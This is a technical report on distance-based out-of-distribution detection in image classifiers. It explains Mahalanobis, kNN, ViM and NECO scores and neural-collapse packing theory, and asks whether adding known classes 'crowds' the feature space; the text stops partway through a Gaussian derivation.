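# Adding Classes to a Neural Network and Distance-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection

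## How distance detectors work and what adding a class changes

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input belongs to none of the classes a neural network has learned. An image classifier whose ten labels are all animals and vehicles will give a photograph of an apple one of those labels, because it has no others. Engineers therefore add a detector, which either accepts the label or flags the input as unfamiliar. Many detectors measure how far the network's internal representation of the input lies from the known classes, and flag the input if that distance is too large.

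How well such a rule works may depend on how many classes the network already covers. Each new class adds a region that the detector treats as familiar, so an unknown input that was far from every known class may now be close to the new one and be accepted. Crowding is the decrease in distance between unknown inputs and their nearest known class as the number of known classes grows. It is hard to demonstrate because adding classes to a network usually changes several other things at once.

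### From an input to a decision

A classifier passes an image through a stack of layers. The layer just before the final classification layer outputs a list of numbers called the feature vector, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) used a ResNet-18, a small standard image network whose feature vectors have 512 entries. Training pulls images of the same class toward similar vectors, so two photographs of dogs can be close together in feature space even if they differ in nearly every pixel.

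The detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and flags the input when $S(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. In this report, a higher score always means a less familiar input. Inputs from the known classes are in-distribution (ID) and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Sun and colleagues choose the threshold from ID data alone, typically so that 95% of ID inputs pass. The detector then wrongly flags the other 5%, and its performance is measured by how many OOD inputs it fails to flag.

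After adding classes, developers can recompute the scores of known inputs and recalibrate the threshold. Crowding therefore makes detection worse only if unknown inputs move closer to their nearest class by a larger proportion than known inputs do.

"Known" here describes an image's category, not its appearance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes a new category, such as a bicycle for a system that has never had a bicycle class, from a change of appearance, such as familiar categories seen at night. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) likewise count a blurry dog as ID in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, if the network has a dog class.

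Researchers report two numbers, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID input. Random guessing gives 50%. Suppose four ID inputs have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and three OOD inputs have scores of 4, 6 and 7, with higher scores meaning less familiar. The OOD input has the higher score in eleven of the twelve possible pairs (the exception is 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 92%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. If that threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 ID images and 60 of 200 OOD images, the FPR95 is 30%.

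A detector can score well on AUROC and poorly on FPR95. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and used SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as the unknown data. Their basic distance score reached an AUROC of 93.9%, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, it accepted about 45% of the house numbers. FPR95 also depends on which inputs a paper treats as "positive". Sun and colleagues use ID inputs. Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unknown ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

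### Four distance scores

The simplest score uses class means. The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$'s training examples, and an input with feature vector $z$ gets its straight-line distance to the closest one:

$$S_{\text{Euclid}}(z)=\min_c \lVert z-\mu_c\rVert$$

This treats a step in any direction as equally suspicious. Real features vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the Mahalanobis score corrects for that by measuring distance in units of the spread. Lee and colleagues fit one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class, giving every class its own mean but all classes the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how training examples scatter around their class means:

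$$S_{\text{Mahal}}(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c),\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. The score is a squared distance. When Lee and colleagues tested it with Tiny ImageNet pictures as the unknown data, it outperformed both the Euclidean score and the usual confidence score, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label.

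The Mahalanobis score adds up contributions from every direction in feature space, including directions that say nothing about class. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked at this direction by direction, with CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes of small photographs) as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown. Unknown inputs lay clearly farther out along the 120 directions of greatest spread. Along the remaining directions the two groups looked alike, but those directions contributed so much to the total that they drowned the useful signal. Their remedy subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, fitted to all the training data without regard to class:

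$$S_{\text{Rel}}(z)=S_{\text{Mahal}}(z)-(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

Where the classes do not differ, the two terms nearly cancel. AUROC in that experiment rose from 75% to 81%.

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score does without means and Gaussians. Sun and colleagues found that the features of each class failed a statistical test for being Gaussian, and proposed keeping the training examples themselves. They scale every feature vector to length one, written $\hat z$, and take the distance to the $k$-th closest stored example $\hat z_{(k)}$:

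$$S_{k\text{NN}}(z)=\lVert \hat z-\hat z_{(k)}\rVert$$

On one CIFAR-10 network, the kNN score had an average FPR95 of 29%, against 38% for Mahalanobis. But Mahalanobis did much better on house numbers (9% against 28%) and much worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%). Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods and also found that none was best on every dataset. A result about crowding in one score therefore may not hold for another.

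### A worked example

In this example, the feature space has two dimensions and two known classes. Class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (0, 20). Both are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and their shared covariance matrix is diagonal, with entries 16 and 1. A threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs is about 7.9 for the Euclidean distance and about 6.0 for the squared Mahalanobis distance.

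Suppose an input $u$ is at (0, 5). Its Euclidean distance to class A is 5, below 7.9, so the Euclidean detector accepts it. Its Mahalanobis score is $5^2/1=25$, far above 6.0, so the Mahalanobis detector flags it, because examples of class A almost never lie five units away vertically. The opposite happens for an input at (9, 0). The Euclidean detector flags it because its distance is 9, while the Mahalanobis detector accepts it because its score is only $9^2/16\approx5.1$.

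The relative score agrees with the Mahalanobis score on $u$, since the subtraction lowers it by only about 0.25. At (12, 0), the plain Mahalanobis score is 9, high enough to flag the point, but the relative score is about −1, well within the familiar range. Both classes have the same horizontal position, so horizontal displacement carries no information about class and the subtraction removes it. This helps when such displacement is noise, but it causes the detector to miss outliers that are unusual only in their horizontal position.

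Then someone adds class C, with its mean at (2, 6) and the same spread as the others. The vector $u$ has not moved, but its nearest class is now C, so its Mahalanobis score drops from 25 to $2^2/16+1^2/1=1.25$. The threshold stays at about 6.0 because the three classes are still well separated vertically, so the detector now accepts $u$, which it used to flag.

No longer flagging $u$ is an improvement if $u$ belongs to class C, which the network has now learned. It is a mistake if $u$ belongs to a fourth class that the network hasn't learned, because the detector used to catch that input. Crowding refers to the second case, so an experiment can measure it properly only if its unknown test inputs still belong to unknown classes after the new classes are added.

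### Near and far unknowns, and the space between

Near-OOD inputs resemble the known classes, which makes them harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, because they too show specific objects, and count handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) measured the difference on a CIFAR-10 network in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*. The FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score was 45% on far-OOD data and 88% on near-OOD data, and that of kNN was 19% and 58%. The difference was smaller for the confidence score, at 52% and 65%. If adding classes turns far unknowns into near ones, distance detectors could miss many more of them.

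An older line of work, open-set recognition, describes the same difficulty in terms of territory. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, pointed out that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label far from all its training data. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, adapted the definition. Draw a ball of radius $r$ around every training example $x_i$, and one large ball $S_o$ that contains all of them. Open space $\mathcal{O}$ is whatever lies inside the large ball and outside all the small ones. For a rule $f$ that equals 1 where it accepts an input as known and 0 elsewhere, the open space risk is

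$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f)=\frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

or in words, the fraction of the accepted territory that lies in open space. A conventional classifier does badly by this measure regardless of how many classes it has, since it divides the whole feature space among them. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Managing the unknown*, call this the problem of over-occupied space. It is easy to confuse with crowding, but a two-class classifier with no detector already has it.

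Distance detectors are better at limiting open space risk. Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on scores that decrease with distance from known data can keep this risk to any chosen level. They warn that the threshold with zero risk may leave the system almost unable to recognise new examples of the classes it knows.

This definition can miss errors caused by crowding, though, because it measures volume and ignores where unknown inputs fall. In the worked example, adding class C puts small balls around C's training examples, and $u$ probably lies inside one. If so, $u$'s location no longer counts as open space, and accepting $u$ adds nothing to the risk even if $u$ is unknown. Zhang and colleagues use a version that weights each region by the probability that an OOD input falls there, so it counts this error. Their version is also closer to what AUROC and FPR95 measure.

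Scheirer and colleagues add a consideration that points the other way. They define the "openness" of a recognition problem as

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2\times\text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes}+\text{target classes}}}$$

where the target classes are those the system should identify. With 100 classes in the test and 10 of them known, openness is 57%; with 50 known, it is 18%. Adding classes uses up unknowns. A system with a longer class list could meet fewer unfamiliar inputs in total while missing a larger share of those it meets, and AUROC and FPR95 would show only the larger share.

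### Three ways to add a class

The most thorough method is joint training, which trains a network on the data for all classes, old and new, at once. Every feature vector changes, including those of unknown inputs, and so do the class means, the covariance and the threshold. Comparing a jointly trained 10-class network with a jointly trained 100-class network therefore means comparing two different feature spaces. Joint training also takes a lot of computing. In 2014, Bendale and Boult cited the five to six days needed to train a 1,000-class image network as their reason for looking at class means instead.

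A cheaper method leaves the network frozen and adds only a mean. Lee and colleagues run the new class's examples through the existing network, average the feature vectors to get $\mu_{C+1}$, compute the new class's own covariance $\Sigma_{C+1}$, and blend it into the shared one:

$$\Sigma\leftarrow\frac{C}{C+1}\,\Sigma+\frac{1}{C+1}\,\Sigma_{C+1}$$

Crowding is easiest to isolate in this setting because the feature vectors don't move. As classes are added, the Euclidean distance from an unknown input to its nearest mean can only fall or stay the same, because the minimum is taken over more means. The same is true of the kNN distance if $k$ stays fixed and the old examples are kept. This is not guaranteed for the Mahalanobis score, because the covariance, which is hard to estimate well, also changes. The drawback of freezing the network is that it never learns to distinguish the new class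 from anything else. Lee and colleagues assume that features learned on the first classes also describe later ones, but this assumption becomes less safe the more the new class differs from the old ones.

Sequential training, or class-incremental learning, updates the network on one group of classes after another, with little or no access to earlier data. As the network adapts to new classes, the old classes' features drift, and the network may lose its ability to recognise them. The stored means of the old classes can then stop matching where their examples fall. These outdated means may make a detector worse even without any crowding. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues found few studies that treat open-set recognition and continual learning together.

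### Three claims about crowding

Ren and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on a Wide ResNet, another standard image network. With the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as unknown, the AUROC was 88%. With the datasets swapped, so that 100 classes were known, it was 75%. The number of classes was not the only difference between the two tests. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, so CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many per class. Its classification task is also harder, and the unknown images are different. When the same group fine-tuned a large pre-trained vision transformer on each dataset, the two figures became 99.9% and 94.4%, so the transformer with 100 known classes did better than the Wide ResNet with 10. Better features can therefore outweigh any effect of the number of classes, though the pre-training may also have included objects like the supposedly unknown ones.

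"The space fills up" can mean three different things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others, so each claim has to be assessed separately.

One claim is that class means move closer together as the number of classes grows. This concerns the network's geometry, so one can test it by measuring distances between the means, without any unknown inputs. Adding classes does not necessarily bring the means closer, because joint training can rearrange all of them at once. Researchers have described a tendency, called neural collapse, for training to spread the means out evenly.

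Another claim is that, as means are added, the nearest one to an input tends to be closer by chance, even if the old classes don't move. In the worked example, classes A and B stayed where they were, but $u$ went from flagged to accepted because the new mean was near it. How much this matters depends on how many means there are, how many directions they can spread out in, and whether known inputs also get closer to their nearest mean. The frozen network is the natural place to test this claim.

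The remaining claim is that as a network is trained on more classes, the inputs still unknown to it resemble the known classes more. A fox will be far from the known classes if the network was trained only on vehicles, but close to them if it was also trained on dogs and wolves. This closeness comes mostly from the animals looking alike, rather than from chance. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) supports the link between resemblance and detection difficulty. It divides CIFAR-100 into ten groups by how similar the class names are in meaning to those of CIFAR-10, and reports that detection gets harder as that similarity increases. However, the known classes stayed fixed in that comparison, so it doesn't show how much adding classes increases resemblance.

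The choice of unknown classes can affect the result of an experiment on adding classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) says that open-set recognition studies usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, so every class that becomes known is also removed from the test unknowns. Studies of OOD detection more often take the unknowns from other datasets, which can stay the same as known classes are added. Zhang and colleagues found ImageNet's 1,000 classes too diverse to sort unknown datasets into "near" and "far" by meaning, so they sorted them by how badly existing detectors did on them. At that scale, the labels are therefore not independent of detector performance.

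## Theory: how much room a feature space has for classes

At the sizes common in image classification, adding classes does not force the class means together. A feature space with $d = 512$ dimensions can hold about $K = 1000$ class means with every pair at least 90 degrees apart, and even with only ten means, the closest pair can't be much more than 90 degrees apart. A greater concern is that adding classes uses up the directions that the class means leave empty, which several detectors depend on.

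### Neural collapse and the simplex

Packing results describe what is possible, and neural collapse gives reason to think that training gets close to it. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, credit the discovery to Papyan, Han and Donoho, who in 2020 studied classifiers trained until the loss approached zero. The features of each class moved closer to their class mean. The means, measured from the overall average, became equally long and equally far apart. The final layer's weight vectors lined up with the means, so the network assigned each input to the class with the nearest mean. A detector that measures distance to the nearest mean therefore suits such a network.

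Equally spaced means form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. To see why no arrangement does better, let $m_1,\dots,m_K$ be vectors of length one pointing from the overall average to each class mean. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative:

$$0\le\Big\lVert\sum_c m_c\Big\rVert^2=K+\sum_{c\neq c'}m_c\cdot m_{c'}$$

The last sum has $K(K-1)$ terms, each the cosine of the angle between two means, so the average cosine is at least $-1/(K-1)$. The closest pair has a cosine at least as large as the average, so its cosine can't be below $-1/(K-1)$ either. The best arrangement is the simplex, which gives every pair a cosine of exactly $-1/(K-1)$. Its vectors sum to zero and span a $(K-1)$-dimensional space, so it fits in the feature space whenever $K$ is at most $d+1$.

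In a space with $d=512$, the angle between any two means of a simplex is 96.4 degrees for 10 classes, 90.6 for 100 and 90.1 for 513. A simplex with more than 513 means doesn't fit in the space, but the closest means can still be 90 degrees apart for up to 1,024 classes if two means are placed at opposite ends of each of the 512 axes. Two classes can be 180 degrees apart, so going from 2 to 10 classes reduces the angle by more than 80 degrees, while going from 10 to 1,024 reduces it by only about 6. For means of length one, the distance between the closest pair falls from 1.49 with 10 classes to 1.41 with 1,024, or about 5%.

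Two dimensions leave much less room. Ten classes spaced evenly around a circle are 36 degrees apart, and no direction is more than 18 degrees from a class mean. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*, trained a network with two-dimensional features on handwritten digits. With three digits, the class means formed a triangle, and with all ten they spread out around the circle.

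These formulas use the effective dimension, which can be far below the width of the layer. If the features of a 512-entry layer vary along only nine directions, the layer has room for 18 class means at least 90 degrees apart, and a nineteenth forces some pair closer. A simplex of ten classes also needs exactly nine directions, so a network that learned ten classes may have developed no others. Joint training on more classes can open new directions, whereas a frozen network has to fit every new class into its existing directions.

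### More classes than dimensions

Some systems have far more classes than dimensions. Liu and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where each person is a class. One dataset has more than 85,000 people, while a typical feature vector has 512 entries. Mathematicians do not know the best arrangement for most such cases, but three sets of theorems give partial answers.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, proved the broadest result. They treat the feature vectors of the training examples as free variables, which the optimiser can put anywhere, on the grounds that a large network is flexible enough to do so. They also assume that every class has the same number of examples, that all features and weight vectors have length one, and that the temperature tends to zero. The temperature is a number that divides the classifier's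 outputs before the softmax, and when it is tiny, the worst-separated example dominates the loss. Under these assumptions, the weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_K$ of the best classifier solve

$$\max_{w_1,\dots,w_K}\ \min_k\ \operatorname{dist}\big(w_k,\ \operatorname{conv}\{w_j:j\neq k\}\big)$$

where "conv" is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the other classes' vectors. In words, the classifier makes the gap between the worst-off class and all the rest as large as possible. Jiang and colleagues call such an arrangement a softmax code. It is a regular polygon when $d=2$ and a simplex when $K\le d+1$.

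This theorem concerns the classifier's weights, while a distance detector uses the class means. Jiang and colleagues need two further conditions to show that the weights and means coincide. No class may be a "rattler", meaning one with a larger gap than the minimum. The softmax codes must also be the arrangements that maximise the smallest distance between any two points. They proved that the second condition holds for $d=2$ and for $K\le d+1$, and conjectured that it holds in all other cases.

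Alcala and colleagues settled the range from $d+2$ to $2d$ classes, which they call the orthoplex regime. In 512 dimensions, this range is 514 to 1,024 classes. They keep the assumptions about free features, unit lengths and vanishing temperature, and show that the features then equal the weights. Rankin had already proved that once $K$ reaches $d+2$, some pair of points must be at 90 degrees or less, and that the smallest angle can be exactly 90 degrees only up to $K=2d$. Not every pair is at 90 degrees, since some means can point in opposite directions. For example, six classes in four dimensions could form a tetrahedron plus two opposite points, or two triangles in separate planes. Which of these gives a lower loss depends on the temperature. Alcala and colleagues leave the case of more than $2d$ classes open.

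Liu and colleagues treat the class means as particles on a sphere that repel one another, and ask which arrangement has the least energy. They prove that if the energy of a pair is a convex and decreasing function of the squared distance between them, the simplex has the least energy for up to $d+1$ classes. They also prove that the opposite-ends arrangement is optimal at exactly $2d$ classes, and that the means cover the sphere uniformly as the number of classes tends to infinity. It is only a hypothesis that ordinary training minimises this energy. The evidence for it is that the energy fell to a low value in the digit networks and in CIFAR-100 networks with 64 and 128 feature dimensions.

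None of this gives an exact angle for 85,000 classes in 512 dimensions, but a simple calculation shows that there is ample room. Among 85,000 directions picked at random, the closest of the 3.6 billion pairs would typically be about 74 degrees apart, and a careful arrangement could increase that angle. In 50 dimensions, the same random choice would leave the closest pair about 42 degrees apart. Jiang and colleagues similarly conclude that the dimension needed to keep a given margin grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of classes.

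Once the simplex no longer fits, some classes have to be closer together than others, and similarity in meaning influences which ones. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with two feature dimensions on cars, trucks, cats and dogs, whose features can form the corners of a square. In all five runs, cats and dogs were at neighbouring corners. Forcing them to opposite corners cut test accuracy to 90.0%, from about 92% for the other two arrangements. With cats and dogs at neighbouring corners, an unknown animal would probably fall in the part of the space where these known animals are already close together.

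### Where unknown inputs land

Well-separated means are of little use if unknown inputs land near one of them anyway. Suppose first that an unknown input points in a random direction. Its cosine with any fixed class mean averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.044 for 512 dimensions. The largest of $K$ such cosines is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\times(\text{expected maximum of }K\text{ standard normal draws})$$

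The expected maximum is 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. The unknown input therefore has a cosine of about 0.07 with the nearest of 10 random class directions, and about 0.14 with the nearest of 1,000. In angles, that is 86 degrees and 82. A fully collapsed network puts known inputs at almost zero degrees from their own mean, so a hundredfold increase in classes would hardly help a random input to pass as known. (The next section works out chance closeness in full, including when the classes are not points.)

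The feature vectors of real unknown inputs, however, do not point in random directions. The same layers process known and unknown inputs, and they respond to patterns that helped separate the known classes, such as the fur and ears that a fox shares with dogs. In a standard ResNet, the feature vector is also an average of activations that cannot be negative, so its coordinates are all zero or positive for every input. In 512 dimensions, only $1/2^{512}$ of all directions meet this condition.

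Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, took a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found the directions along which its training features mainly vary. They then measured each input's residual, the part of its feature vector that lies outside those directions. The average residual was 4.65 for photographs of plant and animal species, 5.04 and 5.16 for two collections of assorted objects, and 8.16 for textures. If the features of unknown inputs were random vectors of similar length, these averages would be about the same. Species photographs resemble ImageNet, which has many animals, and their features stay mostly within the main directions of the ImageNet training features.

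### Directions that the classes leave empty

After collapse, the $K$ class means span only $K-1$ directions, which leaves $d-(K-1)$ directions in which known inputs do not vary. An unknown input with any component in those directions can be recognized as unknown, however close it is to a class mean in the others. A random vector has on average $(K-1)/d$ of its squared length in the directions that the classes use. The table gives the consequences for 512 dimensions, assuming the best possible arrangement of means.

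| Known classes | Angle between closest means | Cosine of a random input with its nearest mean | Empty directions | Share of a random input's squared length in used directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.4° | 0.07 | 503 | 2% |
| 100 | 90.6° | 0.11 | 413 | 19% |
| 513 | 90.1° | 0.13 | 0 | 100% |
| 1,024 | 90.0° | 0.14 | 0 | 100% |

As the number of classes grows from 10 to 513, the angle between class means and the distance to the nearest mean barely change, but the empty directions disappear. Adding classes should therefore have little effect on a detector that compares an input with the class means. A detector that relies on the empty directions should get steadily worse and stop working at $d+1$ classes.

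Wang and colleagues built a detector of the second kind. They compute the $D$ directions of greatest variation in the training features, call the space these span $P$, and score an input by the length of what lies outside it:

$$S_{\text{Res}}(z)=\lVert z^{P^\perp}\rVert$$

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes this score as class-agnostic, because it does not depend on which class the input resembles. The classifier's own outputs depend on nothing else. Wang and colleagues combine the two in a score they call ViM. They multiply the residual by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that it is on average as large as the highest output on training data, and add it to the list of outputs as if it belonged to an extra class called "unknown". The softmax probability of that class is the score. It ranks inputs in the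 same order as

$$\alpha\,\lVert z^{P^\perp}\rVert-\ln\sum_{c=1}^{K}e^{\ell_c}$$

where $\ell_c$ is the network's output for class $c$ before the softmax. A large residual or low outputs will both make an input look unfamiliar.

Empty directions help most with unknowns that look nothing like the known classes. On the ImageNet network, the residual alone had an AUROC of 98% for textures but only 77% for species photographs, in line with their average residuals. ViM raised these to 99% and 89%. The confidence score reached 88% on the species photographs, so ViM barely improved on it there.

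Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, connect the idea to neural collapse directly. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tracked the angle between each class mean and the average feature vector of an unknown dataset. As training went on, the average came closer to a right angle with every class mean, both for CIFAR-100 and for house numbers. Their detector projects the feature vector onto the leading directions of the known data, using a projection matrix $P$, and takes the share of its length that survives:

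$$\text{NECO}(z)=\frac{\lVert Pz\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

Here a high score means the input is familiar. They prove that if the known classes have collapsed to a simplex and the average feature vector of the unknown inputs is at right angles to all of them, that average scores zero and known inputs do not.

The theorem, though, only concerns the average of the unknown inputs' features. If these inputs lay close to many different class means, their features could cancel out and still leave an average at right angles to all of those means. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero for the average does not imply zero for each input, and they hypothesize that the unknown inputs form their own cluster. Near-right angles are also easy to get with ten classes in a wide layer, since even a random direction would be nearly at right angles to the class means.

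Both detectors have problems when there are more classes than dimensions. Wang and colleagues say that the natural choice for $D$ is the number of classes, which is impossible if the layer has fewer dimensions than that. For such networks, they suggest a $D$ between one third and two thirds of the layer's width, based on empirical results. *In or Out?* (2023) uses similar rules: 1,000 directions for layers at least 2,048 wide, 512 for layers at least 768 but less than 2,048 wide, and half the width for narrower layers. For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply their score by the classifier's highest output, and they note that this also helps when there are more classes than dimensions. With this change, their detector no longer depends on direction alone.

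Their results include a rough test of the prediction, on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the known classes and house numbers as the unknown in both cases. With 100 classes instead of 10, the AUROC of the residual score fell from 90% to 73%, NECO from 96% to 89%, Mahalanobis from 90% to 80%, and the confidence score from 92% to 77%. The residual score fell the most, as the theory would suggest, but the confidence score, which uses no empty directions, fell nearly as much. A hundred classes should also leave more than 400 of the 512 directions empty, so other differences between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 probably account for much of the decline.

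### Which directions the Mahalanobis score relies on

The Mahalanobis score looks as if it should belong with the detectors that compare an input with the class means. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that much of its success comes from somewhere else. The score is a sum over directions:

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

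Here $y_i$ is the displacement along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features along that direction, after subtracting class means. If known inputs hardly vary along a direction, its $\lambda_i$ is tiny, so even a small displacement along it adds a lot to the score.

Kamoi and Kobayashi split this sum in two for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unknown data. The nine directions of greatest variance accounted for almost all the variation in the training features. Those nine alone gave an AUROC of 88.1%, slightly below the 89.3% of the plain Euclidean distance. The other 503 alone gave 94.1%, as good as the full score at 93.9%. Kamoi and Kobayashi also fitted a simple classifier to the features to measure how well each group of directions separated the ten classes. The first nine gave an accuracy of 94.1%, essentially the same as all 512,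 while the other 503, though better for detection, gave only 20.5%.

Dropping the class means and measuring the Mahalanobis distance to a single overall mean again gave an AUROC of 93.9% on the same task. This detector does not use class means, so crowding around them cannot hurt it. However, if new classes spread into the low-variance directions, the variance there rises and the same displacement adds less to the distance. The detector could then get worse even if no class mean comes near the unknown inputs.

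Their finding seems to contradict that of Ren and colleagues, who found the useful signal in the 120 directions of greatest spread and noise in the rest. But the two groups used different unknowns. House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, whereas Ren and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 network on the similar photographs of CIFAR-10. A plausible reading is that far unknowns fall outside the directions that the classes use, while near unknowns fall within them and differ only in position. The cut-offs fit this reading, since ten classes need 9 directions and a hundred need 99. It also fits that Ben Ammar and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 46%, worse than guessing, for the residual score on the same near-unknown task with a ResNet-18.

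If that is right, filling the empty directions would mainly damage the detection of far unknowns, because near unknowns were never visible there.

Kamoi and Kobayashi warn against generalising too far. On a network with only two feature dimensions, trained on ten handwritten digits and tested with pictures of clothing, Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than Euclidean distance (81% against 83%). This is the result one would expect from their explanation, because such a network has no empty directions. They also tested networks trained to compare examples rather than to assign labels. With characters from many alphabets as the known data and ordinary handwritten letters and digits as the unknown, Euclidean distance did better on both kinds they tried, by as much as 15 points.

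### Partial collapse

Real networks collapse only partly, which limits how far this theory applies to them. The Mahalanobis results are evidence of this, because if classes had shrunk to points, there would be no spread for the score to measure. Collapse also applies to training examples, and new examples of known classes scatter more widely. Two networks could therefore have the same angles between class means but very different detection rates if one packs its classes more tightly.

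The even spacing is also less reliable with many classes. Jiang and colleagues confirmed their predictions on CIFAR-100 with a layer only ten dimensions wide, but they had to fix the lengths of all features and weights and use a small temperature. Many networks instead train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Jiang and colleagues object to the hypothesis of Liu and colleagues, reporting that weight decay does not produce means of equal length and spacing when the number of classes is relatively large. Unequal class sizes also violate the theorems' assumptions.

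The packing results give the largest possible value for the smallest angle between class means, so uneven spacing can only reduce it. In a real 100-class network, some pairs of means could be far closer than 90.6 degrees. The theory shows that a wide feature space has room to keep the means apart, but not whether training keeps them apart. A later section covers the measurements on trained networks needed to answer that.

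When collapse is only partial, known inputs spill into directions that should be empty, which makes the signal there noisier long before the number of classes reaches $d+1$. The signal does not vanish beyond that point, however, because real class means do not use all directions equally. Wang and colleagues tested the residual score on DeiT, a transformer with 768-dimensional features, which in theory has no empty directions when trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They computed the score from the 256 directions of least variance. Its average AUROC across four unknown datasets was 84%, the same as on a convolutional network with 2,048 dimensions, but its FPR95 was worse, at 74% against 56%. The two networks differ in much besides width, so the comparison cannot show how much of the FPR95 gap comes from having less room.

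## Theory: the nearest of many classes and the fitted covariance

An unknown input can fall close to a known class by chance, and the risk grows with the number of classes. How fast it grows depends on how far apart the classes are relative to their spread. In the Gaussian example below, going from 10 to 1,000 known classes raises the share of unknown inputs that a Mahalanobis detector accepts from 34% to 75%. Doubling the squared distances between classes lowers these shares to 1% and 14%. The earlier estimate that extra classes barely raise a random input's chance of acceptance in a fully collapsed network is for the extreme case where classes have no spread.

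### Many small chances

Suppose that each known class accepts an unknown input with probability $p$, independently of the other classes. The input passes if at least one of the $K$ classes accepts it, which happens with probability

$$P_K=1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p=0.0001$, this probability is 0.1% for 10 classes, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. The probability of a false match grows in the same way with the number of faces or fingerprints a biometric system searches.

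Real classes are not independent. An input far from all the training data is far from every class at once. If the dog class accepts a fox, the wolf class probably accepts it too, and the second acceptance adds nothing. Suppose that 99% of unknown inputs can never pass, and that each class accepts any of the remaining 1% with probability 1%. The average $p$ is still 0.0001, but 1,000 classes now accept only 1% of unknown inputs instead of 9.5%, because the vulnerable inputs run out. In general, if each class accepts input $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and the classes are independent once $x$ is fixed, then

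$$P_K=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-(1-p(x))^K\big]\le 1-(1-\bar p)^K$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of $p(x)$. The more $p(x)$ varies between inputs, the further the true rate falls below the independent one. It still cannot fall as classes are added, provided that the old acceptance regions stay as they are.

Resetting the threshold does little to cancel the increase. A known input is usually closest to the mean of its own class, and adding other classes does not change that distance, so the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs barely changes. A developer could tighten it anyway, but the detector would then flag more known inputs.

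### A Gaussian example

Whitening rescales the feature space so that every class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, which turns the Mahalanobis score into an ordinary squared distance. For example, with $d=100$ directions, the squared distance from a known input to its own class mean follows a chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom. Its average is 100, and its 95th percentile, 124.3, is the threshold.

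Now place the class means, including the mean of one class that the network has not learned, at random. If each coordinate of each mean comes from a Gaussian with variance 0.25, the average squared distance $D$ between two means is 50. The squared distance from the new class's mean to the nearest of $K$ known means is approximately

$$D\left(1-a_K\sqrt{\frac{3}{2d}}\right)$$

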